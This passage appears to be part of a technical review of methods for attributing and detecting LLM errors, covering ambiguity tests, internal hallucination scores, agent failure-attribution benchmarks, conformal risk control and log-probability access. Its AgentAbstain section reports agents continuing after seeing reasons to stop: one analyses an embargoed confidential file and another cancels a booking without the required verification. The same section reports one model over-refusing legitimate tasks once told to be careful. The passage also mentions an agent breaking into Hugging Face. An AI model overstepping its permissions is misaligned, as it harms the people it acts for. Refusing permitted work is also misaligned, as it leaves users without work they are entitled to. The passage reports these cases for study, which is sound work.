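The check is partly circular. The labelling prompt has one model check whether the question lacks details such as a time or place. The clarifying prompt has another model check for unclear times, places and names, and leave the question unchanged if there are none. The two models will often classify the same questions as ambiguous, so questions labelled ambiguous probably receive more edits. Extra detail tends to lower entropy whatever the original cause, so the label would appear to be right even if ambiguity was not the cause.

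Clarifications can also supply missing knowledge, because the prompt allows explanations "grounded in real-world facts". For example, adding "after Robert Borden left office" to the question about 1920 would rule out Borden even for a model that did not know when either man served.

Some of the fall would have happened without any clarification. Suppose a model gives one answer 80% of the time and another 20%. Ten samples will split six to four or evenly about 12% of the time, and the question will then pass the threshold. A new set of ten will usually be more lopsided, so its entropy will be lower. Asking the original question again would have shown how much of the fall came from this selection effect, but Nan and colleagues don't report such a control.

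The consistent order still suggests that the labels contain some information, but it can't show how often they are right. Nan and colleagues acknowledge that they had no true labels for comparison. Hou and colleagues' main test avoids the circularity because people had labelled the questions in advance. But another of their checks is open to the same objection, because they clarified the questions and then measured ambiguity again with the same clarifying prompt. They found that it had dropped sharply.

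Nan and colleagues chose not to use AmbigQA's labels because a question that people find ambiguous may not be ambiguous to a model. This objection is reasonable if the aim is to explain the model's disagreement, but it is less relevant to a user who meant one thing and got a confident answer about another.

The check on missing knowledge is more convincing because it measures accuracy as well as entropy. For hard physics and chemistry questions, the second model named the missing concept, a web search found a passage explaining it, and the first model tried again with that passage. GPT-4o's accuracy on the selected physics questions rose from 29.6% to 72.2%, and Llama-3-8B's from 28.3% to 34.8%. When o1-mini wrote the explanation instead, GPT-4o gained only 14.3 points in physics and 0.4 in chemistry, so the source of the text clearly mattered. Giving the first model a passage about a different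 concept from the same subject would have shown whether the diagnosis mattered too.

The model sometimes failed even when given the right concept. Nan and colleagues inspected 40 of the questions by hand and found that the model still got 23 wrong after receiving the passage, usually because of faulty logic or a slip in a long calculation, which a search wouldn't fix.

### Asking models to name the cause themselves

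Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, tested 18 models on more than 3,500 questions with independent labels. Each model had to answer the question, report that it was unanswerable, or report that it was beyond the model's ability. The unanswerable questions included maths problems with a necessary figure removed. The answerable ones included olympiad mathematics and research questions that normally need a web search. If a model failed an answerable question, its correct response would have been to report that the question was beyond its ability.

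The table shows results on the questions that depend on knowledge. F1 is high only if a model uses a label in most of the cases that call for it and rarely in others.

| Model | F1, question at fault | F1, model at fault |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.2 | 66.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.2 | 67.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.0 | 29.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning | 69.8 | 4.0 |

When models lacked the knowledge to answer a question, they sometimes attributed their uncertainty to the question's wording. One question asked which joke an editor had removed from Wikipedia's page on dragons on a leap day before 2008. This has a definite answer, but models that couldn't provide it often labeled the question vague. A system that relied on this label would ask the user for clarification needlessly.

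A low F1 in the last column doesn't always mean that a model attributed its uncertainty to the question, because a confident wrong answer also counts as a failure to report the model's own limits. Ren and colleagues report that reasoning often lowered this score. On the maths questions, Qwen3-235B scored 84.8 without reasoning and 0 with it. Targeted reinforcement learning on 5,000 altered maths problems raised Qwen3-8B's score from 18.7 to 60.8 on the maths questions and from 35.6 to 54.1 on the knowledge questions.

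*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) tests whether a more recent model, GPT-6-Astra, can tell when a visible uncertainty requires intervention. It groups matched prompts, some of which require intervention and some of which don't. The model made the right decision 92.57% of the time but got all six decisions right in only 65% of groups. If the decisions were independent, a model with that accuracy would get all six right about 63% of the time, so the errors seem to be scattered across groups instead of concentrated in a few hard ones.

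### Association with risk factors

Earlier research looked for causes without intervening. *Quantifying and Attributing the Hallucination of Large Language Models via Association Analysis* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used logistic regression to relate features of the task to errors in OpenAI models from GPT-3 to GPT-4. When asked to explain rare Wikipedia terms, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 made significantly fewer errors on the more frequent ones. On logic puzzles, GPT-4 made more errors as the number of rules increased.

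GPT-4's logistic regression coefficient for each additional rule was 0.20, which means that each rule multiplies the odds of an error by e^0.20, or 1.22. Du and colleagues mistakenly interpret this as multiplying the error rate. GPT-4 failed on 43% of the puzzles, which is odds of 0.75. One more rule would raise the odds to 0.92, or an error rate of 48%.

The regression can control only for the other features that were measured. Rare terms may also have less reliable sources or more confusing names, and the researchers couldn't make a term more common in the training data to see what changed. Their results help predict which questions will be hard for the model, but they can't show why a particular answer was wrong or whether a search would have corrected it.

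### What would prove an attribution right

If ambiguity caused an error, the right clarification would have prevented it, but a document about the facts would not. A strong test would therefore try every intervention on every question, regardless of the label the method assigned. In separate trials, researchers would clarify the question, supply the missing fact, supply an unrelated passage of the same length, and repeat the question unchanged. If the labels are right, clarification should help most on questions labelled ambiguous, and the missing fact should help most on those labelled as knowledge gaps. The unrelated passage and the repeated question would show how much answers improve without clarification or the missing fact.

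Goloburda and colleagues' triplets would suit this test because people checked the cause of uncertainty built into each question. The clarification should come from a real or simulated user who had a particular meaning in mind from the start. If a model guesses the meaning instead, the answers may become consistent without becoming useful.

For the same reason, the test should measure whether the user gets the right answer. Suppose a model gives the user's intended meaning a probability of 0.4 and another meaning 0.6. A poor clarification changes these to 0.1 and 0.9. Entropy falls from 0.67 to 0.33 nats, but the model is now less likely to choose the meaning the user intended. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) avoids this problem by scoring a clarifying question by how much the exchange shifts probability towards the user's true goal.

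Output variability needs a different test because the claim is that no remedy is necessary. The researchers would have to check each distinct answer and find that all of them are correct. If they checked against an incomplete list of correct answers, they would mistake harmless variety for error.

Some errors have more than one cause. Canada had two prime ministers in 1920, Borden and then Meighen, but a model with information only about Borden will treat a question about that year's prime minister as unambiguous. It needs a document that mentions Meighen before it can generate a question about which part of the year the user meant. Ren and colleagues left such cases out of their benchmark, and a test that allows only one remedy per question would mislabel them.

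## Studies that locate the faulty step in retrieval systems and agents

A system that searches documents can answer even a clear question wrongly, and the remedy depends on which step failed. Suppose a user asks when a museum opened. According to a good source, builders finished it in 1987 and it opened in 1991, but the model may have learned a wrong year, 1985, in training. The table shows the pattern each failure should produce, with a correct answer for comparison.

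| What happened | Answer | Output entropy | Likelihood gain | Do the documents support the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant found, nothing remembered | Varies | High | Near 0 | No |
| False source followed | 1993 | Low | High | Yes |
| Good source ignored in favour of memory | 1985 | Low | Near 0 or negative | No |
| Good source misread | 1987 | Low | High | No |
| Good source used correctly | 1991 | Low | High | Yes |

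These patterns follow from the definitions, and real cases will not fit them as neatly. For example, Soudani and colleagues found that irrelevant documents can make answers much more consistent, so entropy may also be low after a failed search.

An answer taken from a false source looks exactly like a correct one, and only another source could show that it is wrong. When a model ignores a source that contains the answer, the result looks the same as when the search fails and the model answers from memory. Joren and colleagues' sufficiency test can tell these two cases apart, because the retrieved documents contain an answer only in the first. A misreading should be distinguishable because the documents make the answer more likely but don't support it.

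### Separating reliance on documents from reliance on memory

Another way to tell whether a model used its documents is to examine its internal computations. Each layer of a language model has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which researchers generally think stores most of what the model learned in training. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) measures the two separately.

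1. **External context score.** For each new token and each attention head, take the 10% of document tokens that receive the most attention. Average their hidden states and compute the cosine similarity with the new token's hidden state. A high score suggests that the model is using what it attended to.
2. **Parametric knowledge score.** Convert the hidden state into token probabilities just before and just after the feed-forward network. The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions, which is 0 if the network changed nothing.

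If two tokens have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 before the network and 0.9 and 0.1 after it, the divergence is 0.10 nats. ReDeEP then computes

risk = Σ αP − Σ βE

where P is the parametric knowledge score of selected layers, E is the external context score of selected heads, and α and β are positive weights. It averages the risk over the tokens in the response. Another version works on chunks of text instead of single tokens.

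In Llama-2-7B-chat, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had a higher average external context score on truthful responses than on hallucinated ones, which contain statements that the documents contradict or don't support. The feed-forward networks in later layers changed the probabilities more on hallucinated responses.

Sun and colleagues also tested for causation by adding noise to the attention heads most associated with copying and by amplifying the later feed-forward networks. Both changes made truthful responses less likely, and had a larger effect than the same changes to other heads and networks. This shows that these parts of the model affect whether responses are truthful, but not that they caused any particular hallucination.

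The table gives the AUROC on two datasets. RAGTruth has human-labelled answers, summaries and descriptions of data, and Dolly (AC) has tasks with accurate documents. The RAGAS method checks a response against the documents.

| Score | Llama-2-7B, RAGTruth | Llama-2-7B, Dolly | Llama-3-8B, RAGTruth | Llama-3-8B, Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.591 | 0.700 | 0.702 | 0.601 |
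| Semantic entropy probe | 0.714 | 0.607 | 0.700 | 0.516 |
| RAGAS | 0.729 | 0.665 | 0.678 | 0.687 |
| ReDeEP, tokens | 0.733 | 0.688 | 0.752 | 0.670 |
| ReDeEP, chunks | 0.746 | 0.795 | 0.729 | 0.735 |

ReDeEP's chunk version beat entropy in all four comparisons, but it beat RAGAS by only 0.017 on RAGTruth with Llama-2-7B. That lead may be too small to justify using ReDeEP, which needs access to the model's internals, when RAGAS does not.

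The experiments tested whether ReDeEP detects hallucinations, but not whether its two scores identify the failed step. A low external context score could mean that the model never attended to the right passage, or that it did but then lost the information. Sun and colleagues found that the second problem was more common. They also restricted the method to accurate and relevant documents. If a model copied a false source, its external context score would be high and ReDeEP would rate the answer as safe.

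### Adding semantic entropy to the internal scores

*SEReDeEP* (Wang, 2025) keeps ReDeEP's structure but replaces both measurements with semantic entropy probes. The new parametric score is the absolute change in the probe's estimate across a feed-forward network. The new context score is the number of standard deviations between the estimate at the current token and the mean estimate at the document tokens it attends to. If the document tokens average 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the current token has 0.6, the score is 2.

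It isn't clear what this context score means, because the probe learned to predict how much a model's answers vary, and a word in a retrieved document has no set of answers. The formula also subtracts the context score from the risk, so a token with higher estimated entropy than its sources counts as safer, although high entropy is normally a warning of error.

The gains over ReDeEP were small. The table shows AUROC on RAGTruth and on HalluRAG, a set with labels for individual sentences.

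| Model | RAGTruth, ReDeEP | RAGTruth, SEReDeEP | HalluRAG, ReDeEP | HalluRAG, SEReDeEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.783 | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.763 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.699 | 0.703 | 0.707 | 0.732 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.761 | 0.784 | 0.693 | 0.712 |

Wang reports accuracy gains of more than 3% on both datasets, but every gain in the results is below 3 percentage points, and Llama 3's accuracy on HalluRAG fell from 86.0% to 84.8%. Wang also tuned the weights and the number of heads and layers separately for each model and dataset, which could account for differences this small.

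### Finding the step where an agent failed

Because an agent acts through tools over many steps, it can fail in many more places than a system that searches once and answers. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, note that an early mistake may become visible only many steps later, and they list tracing such failures to their cause as an open problem.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a benchmark that tests whether language models can locate the error that caused a failure. It has 184 labelled failures from 127 multi-agent systems working on research questions. The model must name the responsible agent and the decisive error, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the task succeed.

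Three experts spent a total of 84 hours reading the logs and choosing the decisive step in each. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and discussed those until they agreed. The labels are expert judgements about what would have happened if a step had been corrected, because the experts did not correct each step and run the system again.

Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using GPT-4o as a judge to find the error in a log. It read the whole log at once, read step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the error. The table shows how often it named the exact step, both when it was given the correct answer to the original question and when it was not. Some logs come from systems designed by an algorithm and have at most 10 steps. The others come from Magentic-One, which people designed, and have up to 130 steps.

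| Method | Generated systems, answer given | Generated systems, no answer | Magentic-One, answer given | Magentic-One, no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 19.1% | 19.1% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Whole log | 12.5% | 13.5% | 5.3% | 3.5% |
| Step by step | 25.5% | 15.3% | 7.0% | 8.8% |
| Halving | 24.0% | 16.6% | 6.9% | 6.9% |

The best method located the faulty step with an average accuracy of 14.2% over the four columns of results, compared with 11.6% for random choice. When the judge had no reference answer, as is normal in a running system, all three methods did worse than chance on the generated systems. Accuracy fell to almost zero on the longest logs. Naming the responsible agent was easier, and the best method did so correctly 53.5% of the time.

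### Disagreement over the true cause

Part of the difficulty comes from how Zhang and colleagues define the faulty step. When they imagine correcting a step, they also assume that the agents act correctly from then on. Under that assumption, correcting the first mistake always leads to success, even if the mistake was harmless. This fits an observation in *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) that Who&When generally labels the first mistake, although some of its logs have several plausible failure points.

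*AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) looks for the first failure from which the agent never recovers. It describes a Who&When log in which the labelled error was a web-browsing problem. The system recovered by switching to an agent that reads files, and failed only later, when it invented a file path. A judge that named the file path would be wrong by Who&When's label but right by AgentRx's definition.

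Some failures have no single decisive step. If an agent misreads a price and also uses the wrong exchange rate, correcting either mistake alone still leaves the total wrong. Neither mistake would count as decisive under the definition in *Who Broke the System?* (2026), which corrects one step at a time. *FALAT* (2026) instead looks for the smallest set of steps whose correction would be enough to fix the result.

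The AgentRx benchmark has 170 failed runs. Three people independently labelled 30 of them, and their average agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.89. The researchers also categorized each critical failure. Based on their percentages, the most common category was misreading a tool's output, which occurred in about 52 of the 170 runs, while the agent invented information in about 17. Misreading a tool's output is the agent equivalent of a retrieval system misreading a document.

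The diagnostic method, also called AgentRx, turns tool descriptions, company policies and earlier results into rules, then checks every step against them. In one run, a shop's system returned a list of T-shirts and the agent reported 11 available options. AgentRx wrote a rule to recount the list, and the count didn't match. A judge model then uses the broken rules to pick the critical step. The table compares AgentRx with the same judge, GPT-5, working without these rule checks.

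| Source of the runs | Median steps | Judge alone | AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail service (τ-bench) | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Cloud incidents (Flash) | 3 | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Magentic-One | 33 | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| Earlier benchmarks | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% |

Scores on Flash are high mostly because there are few steps to choose from. The AgentRx column also reports the best of several configurations for each row, so a team that had to pick one in advance should expect somewhat lower scores. Broken rules can also mislead the judge. In one Magentic-One run, the agent wrongly assumed that it had downloaded a PDF, but the judge blamed a safety filter that blocked it much later.

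### Attribution as a search through long logs

Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* that judges fail on long logs because they settle on a plausible explanation before reading enough. They cite a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by an agent running on OpenAI models. Investigators analysed more than 70,000 messages and files, and on each pass they found evidence they had previously missed.

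The Continual Search method gives the judge three more turns after its first diagnosis, each with instructions to challenge that diagnosis and look for evidence it hasn't read. In a control condition, the judge only reconsiders its answer. The new benchmark, MegaRCA-Mix, has 50 human-labelled failures with a median of 286,000 tokens of logs and other files. Its F1 score measures whether the judge names the right kind of failure, not the exact step. On TELBench, which has 33 runs, the judge must locate the passage with the earliest harmful error.

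| Benchmark and judge | First diagnosis | Reconsidering | Continual Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| MegaRCA-Mix, Opus 4.8 | 0.471 | 0.479 | 0.608 |
| MegaRCA-Mix, GPT-5.5 | 0.356 | 0.569 | 0.569 |
| TELBench, Opus 4.8 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.152 |
| TELBench, GPT-5.5 | 0.182 | 0.212 | 0.242 |
| Who&When, Opus 4.8 | 0.373 | 0.349 | 0.349 |
| Who&When, GPT-5.5 | 0.516 | 0.492 | 0.437 |

On MegaRCA-Mix, the instruction to read more accounted for Opus 4.8's improvement, while GPT-5.5 improved just as much by simply reconsidering. On TELBench, each judge gained two correct runs. On the short logs of Who&When, where the judge had probably read everything already, further turns led it to abandon correct answers.

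On TRAIL, a benchmark of 148 long runs, Opus 4.8 scored 0.482 with one diagnosis but only 0.430 with a majority vote over four independent ones. Continual Search scored 0.543 and cost about half as much as the vote. If a judge tends to miss the same evidence each time, low entropy over its diagnoses is weak evidence that they are right.

Raj and colleagues also warn that many commercial models hide their reasoning. If an agent makes its decisive mistake in reasoning that is missing from the log, the first visible error is a consequence of that mistake.

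### Whether an entropy peak marks the faulty step

None of these diagnostic methods uses the agent's own output entropy. An obvious test would be to compute entropy at every step of a failed run and check whether it is highest at the labelled error, but few studies do anything similar.

The nearest match is *MedEvo* (2026), which trains a model to reason about medical images. When the model answers a question wrongly, the method splits its reasoning into steps and scores each one by the average and the 90th percentile of its token entropies. It then measures how far each score rises above those of the preceding steps, so a step that scores 0.9 after several that averaged 0.3 would stand out. These rises are used only to suggest where the error may be. A separate auditor, which has the image, the question and the reasoning, decides where it is. The method examines reasoning about a single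 question rather than a series of actions with tools.

Chakrabarti found that in long answers, token entropy rose sharply at the first false claim and then fell, which gives some reason to expect entropy to peak at an agent's faulty step. But an agent's run is different because tools keep adding new information. Suppose an agent confidently copies the wrong order number at step 4, and at step 9 a tool reports that the order doesn't exist. Entropy may well be highest at step 9, where the agent has to work out what to do next, even though that step contains no error.

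Judge models make a similar mistake. *FALAT* notes that they often blame a step for an error it inherited from an earlier one. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) addresses this by giving every step an error score, then using the model's attention patterns to shift blame from late steps to the earlier ones they depended on. An entropy signal would probably need the same correction.

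*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) computes a reward for each step, predicts that the step with the lowest reward is the decisive error, and checks the prediction on 184 labelled failures. Researchers could easily test entropy the same way by substituting it for the reward, then comparing the result with choosing a step at random and with always choosing the same position in the log. They would need the agent's token probabilities, which a text log doesn't contain.

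### Agents that had seen a reason to stop

Even a signal that found the faulty step would help only if the agent acted on it. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. The tasks in each pair differ in a single detail, and the agent should carry out one and refuse or ask for clarification on the other. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs.

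In some of the tasks, the reason to stop appears only after the agent has begun, when a necessary tool fails, sources conflict, or a file is found to contain a warning. Liu and colleagues examined all 1,637 runs of this kind.

| Outcome | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Stopped or raised the problem | 62.6% |
| Saw the reason to stop and went on | 27.6% |
| Never came across the reason | 8.6% |
| Acted before the reason was visible | 1.2% |

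The agent had therefore seen the reason in 74% of the failures. It saw the reason and continued in 17.5% of runs with Claude Opus 4.7 and 38.1% of runs with MiniMax M2.5.

"Saw" means only that the reason appeared in a tool's output. In one task, location records put a user at two places about 7 km apart within 10 minutes, which is impossible on foot. Every model tested on it received those records, and none flagged them. Liu and colleagues conclude that most failures are of compliance rather than awareness, but cases like this one look more like failures of awareness.

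Other cases fit their conclusion better. GPT-5.4 opened a file marked confidential and embargoed, acknowledged the marking, and then wrote an analysis of the file. A signal of missing evidence would not have prevented this, because the file supported the analysis. The text could therefore pass a faithfulness check, and the model could have written it with low entropy. Both measurements concern whether a statement is likely to be right, but the agent should not have written the analysis at all.

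In another task, evidence really was missing. The agent was allowed to cancel a booking only if a verification tool had approved it, but the tool returned only errors. GPT-5 tried the tool four times and refused to cancel, while GPT-5.5 tried five times and cancelled anyway. A warning about missing evidence would have added nothing to the five errors GPT-5.5 had already seen. Such a warning could be more useful in the 8.6% of runs where the agent never encountered the problem, if it led the agent to check further before acting.

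Telling agents to be more careful has mixed effects. Liu and colleagues added an instruction to check each request and refuse if anything failed the check. The share of pairs that Gemini 3 Flash got right rose from 40.1% to 62.9%. For Claude Opus 4.7 it fell from 59.1% to 51.2%, because the model began to refuse many tasks it should have done. For the booking, software that blocks the cancel command until verification succeeds would be more reliable. The embargoed file would need a different rule, written in advance.

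## Thresholds, costs and results in deployed systems

In selective prediction, a system either answers or declines, depending on a risk score. When the score is above the threshold, a deployed system can also revise the answer, search again or send the question to a person.

### One answer through a refinement loop

In *Entropy-Guided Loop*, Correa and de Matos (2025) built a system that uses GPT-4.1-mini and revises an answer when its score is high.

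1. The model drafts an answer, and the system keeps the probabilities of each token and its most likely alternatives.
2. Software computes the draft's perplexity, its highest token entropy, and the number of tokens with a probability below 0.5.
3. If perplexity is above 1.4, the highest entropy is above 1.5 nats, or at least three tokens are below 0.5, the software writes an uncertainty report. The report lists the uncertain tokens, their alternatives and a few words of context. If none of these conditions holds, the draft goes to the user.
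4. The model receives the question, the draft and the report, and revises the answer once.

In one example, the question is whether artificial general intelligence is likely by 2030. The model wrote "likely" with a probability of 28%, ahead of "unlikely" (25%), "possible" (20%), "uncertain" (15%) and "improbable" (12%). The entropy was 1.56 nats, high enough to trigger a revision, and the new answer was more cautious. Entropy over five candidates can't exceed ln 5, or 1.61 nats, so this trigger fires only when all five are almost equally likely.

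The table shows the results when Correa and de Matos removed parts of the system. Quality is correctness as rated by people, relative to an unnamed, more expensive reasoning model.

| Version | Quality | Answers revised | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 78.3% | 0% | 0.58 |
| Perplexity as the only trigger | 87.3% | 18.4% | 0.82 |
| No alternatives in the report | 89.8% | 31.2% | 1.00 |
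| Full system | 94.7% | 31.2% | 1.00 |

The full system cost $0.0007 to $0.0011 per question, compared with $0.0019 to $0.0058 for the reasoning model. Listing the alternatives seems to help, since quality fell by 4.9 points without them. But Correa and de Matos didn't test versions that revised every answer or a random 31% of them. Some of the gain may come from giving the model a second attempt, in which case the entropy threshold matters less than it appears to.

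Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. In the paper's sample of 50,000 tokens, about 10% had a confidence below 40%. At that rate, an average answer of 30 tokens would contain about three such tokens, enough to trigger a revision, yet the system revised only 31% of answers. One table gives a response time of 6 to 110 seconds, while another gives an average of about 4 seconds even with a revision. Both authors work at Monostate, the company behind the system, so these results are best treated as a vendor's early figures.

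### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose a system gives 10,000 answers and 3% are wrong. A detector flags 80% of the wrong answers and 15% of the right ones.

| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 240 | 1,455 | 1,695 |
| Not flagged | 60 | 8,245 | 8,305 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

Only 240 of the 1,695 flags mark real errors, or about one in seven. If the same detector were tested on 5,000 wrong answers and 5,000 right ones, 4,000 of its 4,750 flags would mark real errors, or 84%. Its AUROC would be the same in both cases, because AUROC doesn't depend on how common errors are.

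Whether one real error in seven flags is acceptable depends on how the flags are handled. If a person spends five minutes on each flag, reviewing them all takes 141 hours, or about 35 minutes per error found. That could be reasonable for drug doses but not for film trivia. Automatic revision saves reviewers' time but can introduce new errors. If it corrects half of the 240 flagged errors and spoils 10% of the 1,455 flagged answers that were right, it removes 120 errors and adds about 145. Correa and de Matos warn that some revisions overcorrect, but they don't report how many.

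A threshold tuned on a balanced test set is usually too low for a system that is rarely wrong. By Bayes' rule,

odds of error given the score = odds of error overall × P(score | wrong) / P(score | right)

If a score is equally common among right and wrong answers, an answer with that score has a 50% chance of being wrong on a balanced set but only a 3% chance in this system. For the chance to reach 50% here, the score would have to be about 32 times as common among wrong answers as among right ones.

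The threshold should also reflect the cost of each mistake. If a check costs $5, always finds the error, and saves $100 when it does, it is worth making whenever the chance of error is above 5%.

Correcting for the error rate isn't enough if the detector's own rates change too. Soudani and colleagues found that even irrelevant documents can lower entropy, so adding a search tool could change both the 80% and the 15%. Checking this takes a lot of work because the 60 missed errors are among thousands of good answers. A random sample of 300 unflagged answers would contain only about two of them.

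### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control uses labelled cases to choose a threshold that keeps the average risk within a set limit. *Taming Variability* (Pang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that can release an answer, decline, try again or escalate.

1. Define a loss that is 1 if the system releases a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. Declining always counts as 0.
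2. Collect n answers from the kind of questions that the system will face, and label each one right or wrong.
3. Choose the loosest threshold that satisfies (k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α, where k is the number of wrong answers it would release and α is the risk budget.

With 999 labelled answers and a budget of 2%, the threshold can let through at most 19 wrong answers, since (19 + 1)/1,000 = 0.02. If 30 of the 999 are wrong, the system must hold back at least 11 of them, along with any right answers that have equal or higher risk scores.

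The added 1 allows for the next answer being wrong. If the next question comes from the same source as the labelled ones, it is equally likely to occupy any position among the n + 1 cases, so its expected loss can't exceed the highest average loss those cases could have. Because of the added 1, a 2% budget needs at least 49 labelled answers, and with exactly 49 the threshold must be strict enough to withhold every wrong one.

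Pang and colleagues divide the labelled cases into batches, then resample or randomly weight the cases in each batch. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions, random weighting gave the most stable thresholds. But the method needs a larger correction, 1/(G + 1) for G batches. With 20 batches the correction is 0.048, so a system with a 2% budget would have to fall back on its strictest setting, no matter how many answers each batch contained.

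### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee limits the share of all questions that get a wrong answer, not the share of released answers that are wrong. If a system with a 2% limit answers only half of its questions, up to 4% of the answers that users see could be wrong. The guarantee also holds only on average over all users and over possible sets of labelled cases, so one group of users can have a much higher error rate than another.

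The guarantee holds even if the risk score is useless, but the system then has to decline more questions. With a random score and an error rate of 3%, meeting a 2% budget means declining about a third of all questions. If 3% of all answers are confident errors, with an entropy of 0, the system can meet that budget only by declining every question. Phillips and colleagues found the same kind of limit with strict error targets.

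Inaccurate labels also weaken the guarantee. Pang and colleagues scored factual errors by comparing answers with reference texts using BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. Their guarantee therefore limits the average BERTScore-based error across all questions, and this average may differ from the rate of false statements.

A change in users or questions breaks the guarantee because the labelled cases no longer represent incoming ones. Suppose that, at the chosen threshold, a shop's assistant releases wrong answers to 1% of routine questions and 6% of questions about a new product. If 80% of questions are routine, the overall rate is 2%. If questions about the product then grow to 60% of the total, the rate doubles to 4%, although neither the model nor the threshold has changed. A new version of the model can have a similar effect. The calculation does not detect these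 changes, so the operator has to collect and label fresh cases to find them.

### Access to log probabilities

The refinement loop needs token probabilities, which many current services don't provide. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, says to remove requests for log probabilities unless reasoning is turned off. Developers can't turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so these models can't supply log probabilities. Developers can turn it off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but this may make the answers worse. Microsoft also listed log probabilities as unsupported for reasoning models on its Azure service in 2025.

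Turning reasoning off didn't always work with earlier models. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user found that GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives per token. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the probability of the chosen token but gave an error when asked for two or more alternatives. That probability is enough to calculate perplexity but not token entropy. Another user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4 but an error from GPT-5.4-mini.

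Developers can call Claude through OpenAI's software, but Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* states that this route never returns log probabilities. The route also returns only one answer per request, so ten samples take ten requests. Claude 4.7 and later models reject any temperature below 1, which rules out methods that need greedy decoding. The page doesn't cover log probabilities in Anthropic's own interface.

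Google introduced log probabilities for Gemini on its Vertex AI service in July 2025 and suggested using them to evaluate answers based on retrieved documents. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt later reported getting none from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash, although the older 2.5 Flash still returned them. In another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer posted an error message stating that Gemini 3.1 Pro did not support the feature, which had worked until that day. These user reports may not describe the current service.

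A company that uses log probabilities to detect errors can lose its detector by upgrading to a model that doesn't provide them. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer asked whether log probabilities would return and what other methods could score confidence.

Open-weight models don't have this problem. In *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*, Moslonka and Garnier (2025) ran four models with 8 to 24 billion parameters on vLLM, a program for serving such models, and used only the top few probabilities at each token. Their basic score is the average token entropy in a single answer. A trained version learns a separate weight for each rank, so the second most likely token can count for more or less than the tenth.

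They also calculated that missing tokens with a total probability of Q, spread over N tokens, can add at most Q ln(N/Q) to the entropy. With 2% of the probability missing and a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, the limit is 0.31 nats. If the model samples only from its top 50 tokens and the service shows 15 of them, the limit drops to 0.15 nats. A short list is therefore good enough when it covers nearly all the probability.

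Without log probabilities, a system can still sample several answers and compute discrete semantic entropy. Pang and colleagues offer another option that needs only the text. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers, and the score for an answer is

E = √(average squared cosine similarity to all n answers, including itself)

A high E means that an answer resembles the others, but an embedding can miss the one word that changes an answer's meaning. If every pair among ten contradictory answers had the 0.91 similarity that Hoche and colleagues found, each answer would have an E of 0.92 and appear to be part of a consensus.

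### The cost of ten samples

Correa and de Matos found that extracting the probabilities, computing the scores and writing the report took 0.18 seconds, compared with 2.8 seconds for the draft.

Sampling costs far more. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Suppose each question comes with 3,000 tokens of documents, and the model writes 500 tokens, including its reasoning. One answer costs $0.055 and ten cost $0.55, so sampling ten answers to each of 10,000 questions raises the bill from $550 to $5,500. If sampling worked as well as the detector in the earlier example, it would find 240 errors for the extra $4,950, or about $21 per error, excluding the cost of reviewing the flags. The model still has to write ten answers per question, although reusing stored input can lower the price and running the samples in parallel can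 limit the delay.

A cheaper design samples two answers and draws the other eight only if they disagree. If the first two disagree on 20% of questions, the design averages 3.6 answers per question and costs $1,980. It is less sensitive, because a model that splits its answers 80 to 20 will still give two matching answers 68% of the time.

Combining two samples with the model's stated confidence, as Del and colleagues did, would cost about $1,100. This method beat agreement among eight samples in their tests, but a team would need to repeat the test on its own model before relying on the method.

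### Grounding checks from cloud providers

Cloud providers also sell tools that check whether documents support an answer. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has one called contextual grounding, which scores an answer against a reference text and rejects or flags it if the score is below a threshold. It doesn't need the model's log probabilities. AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP03 Monitor for hallucination propagation* recommends high thresholds for safety-critical uses and lower ones for creative work. For important answers, it also recommends having a second model compare the answer with the original text.

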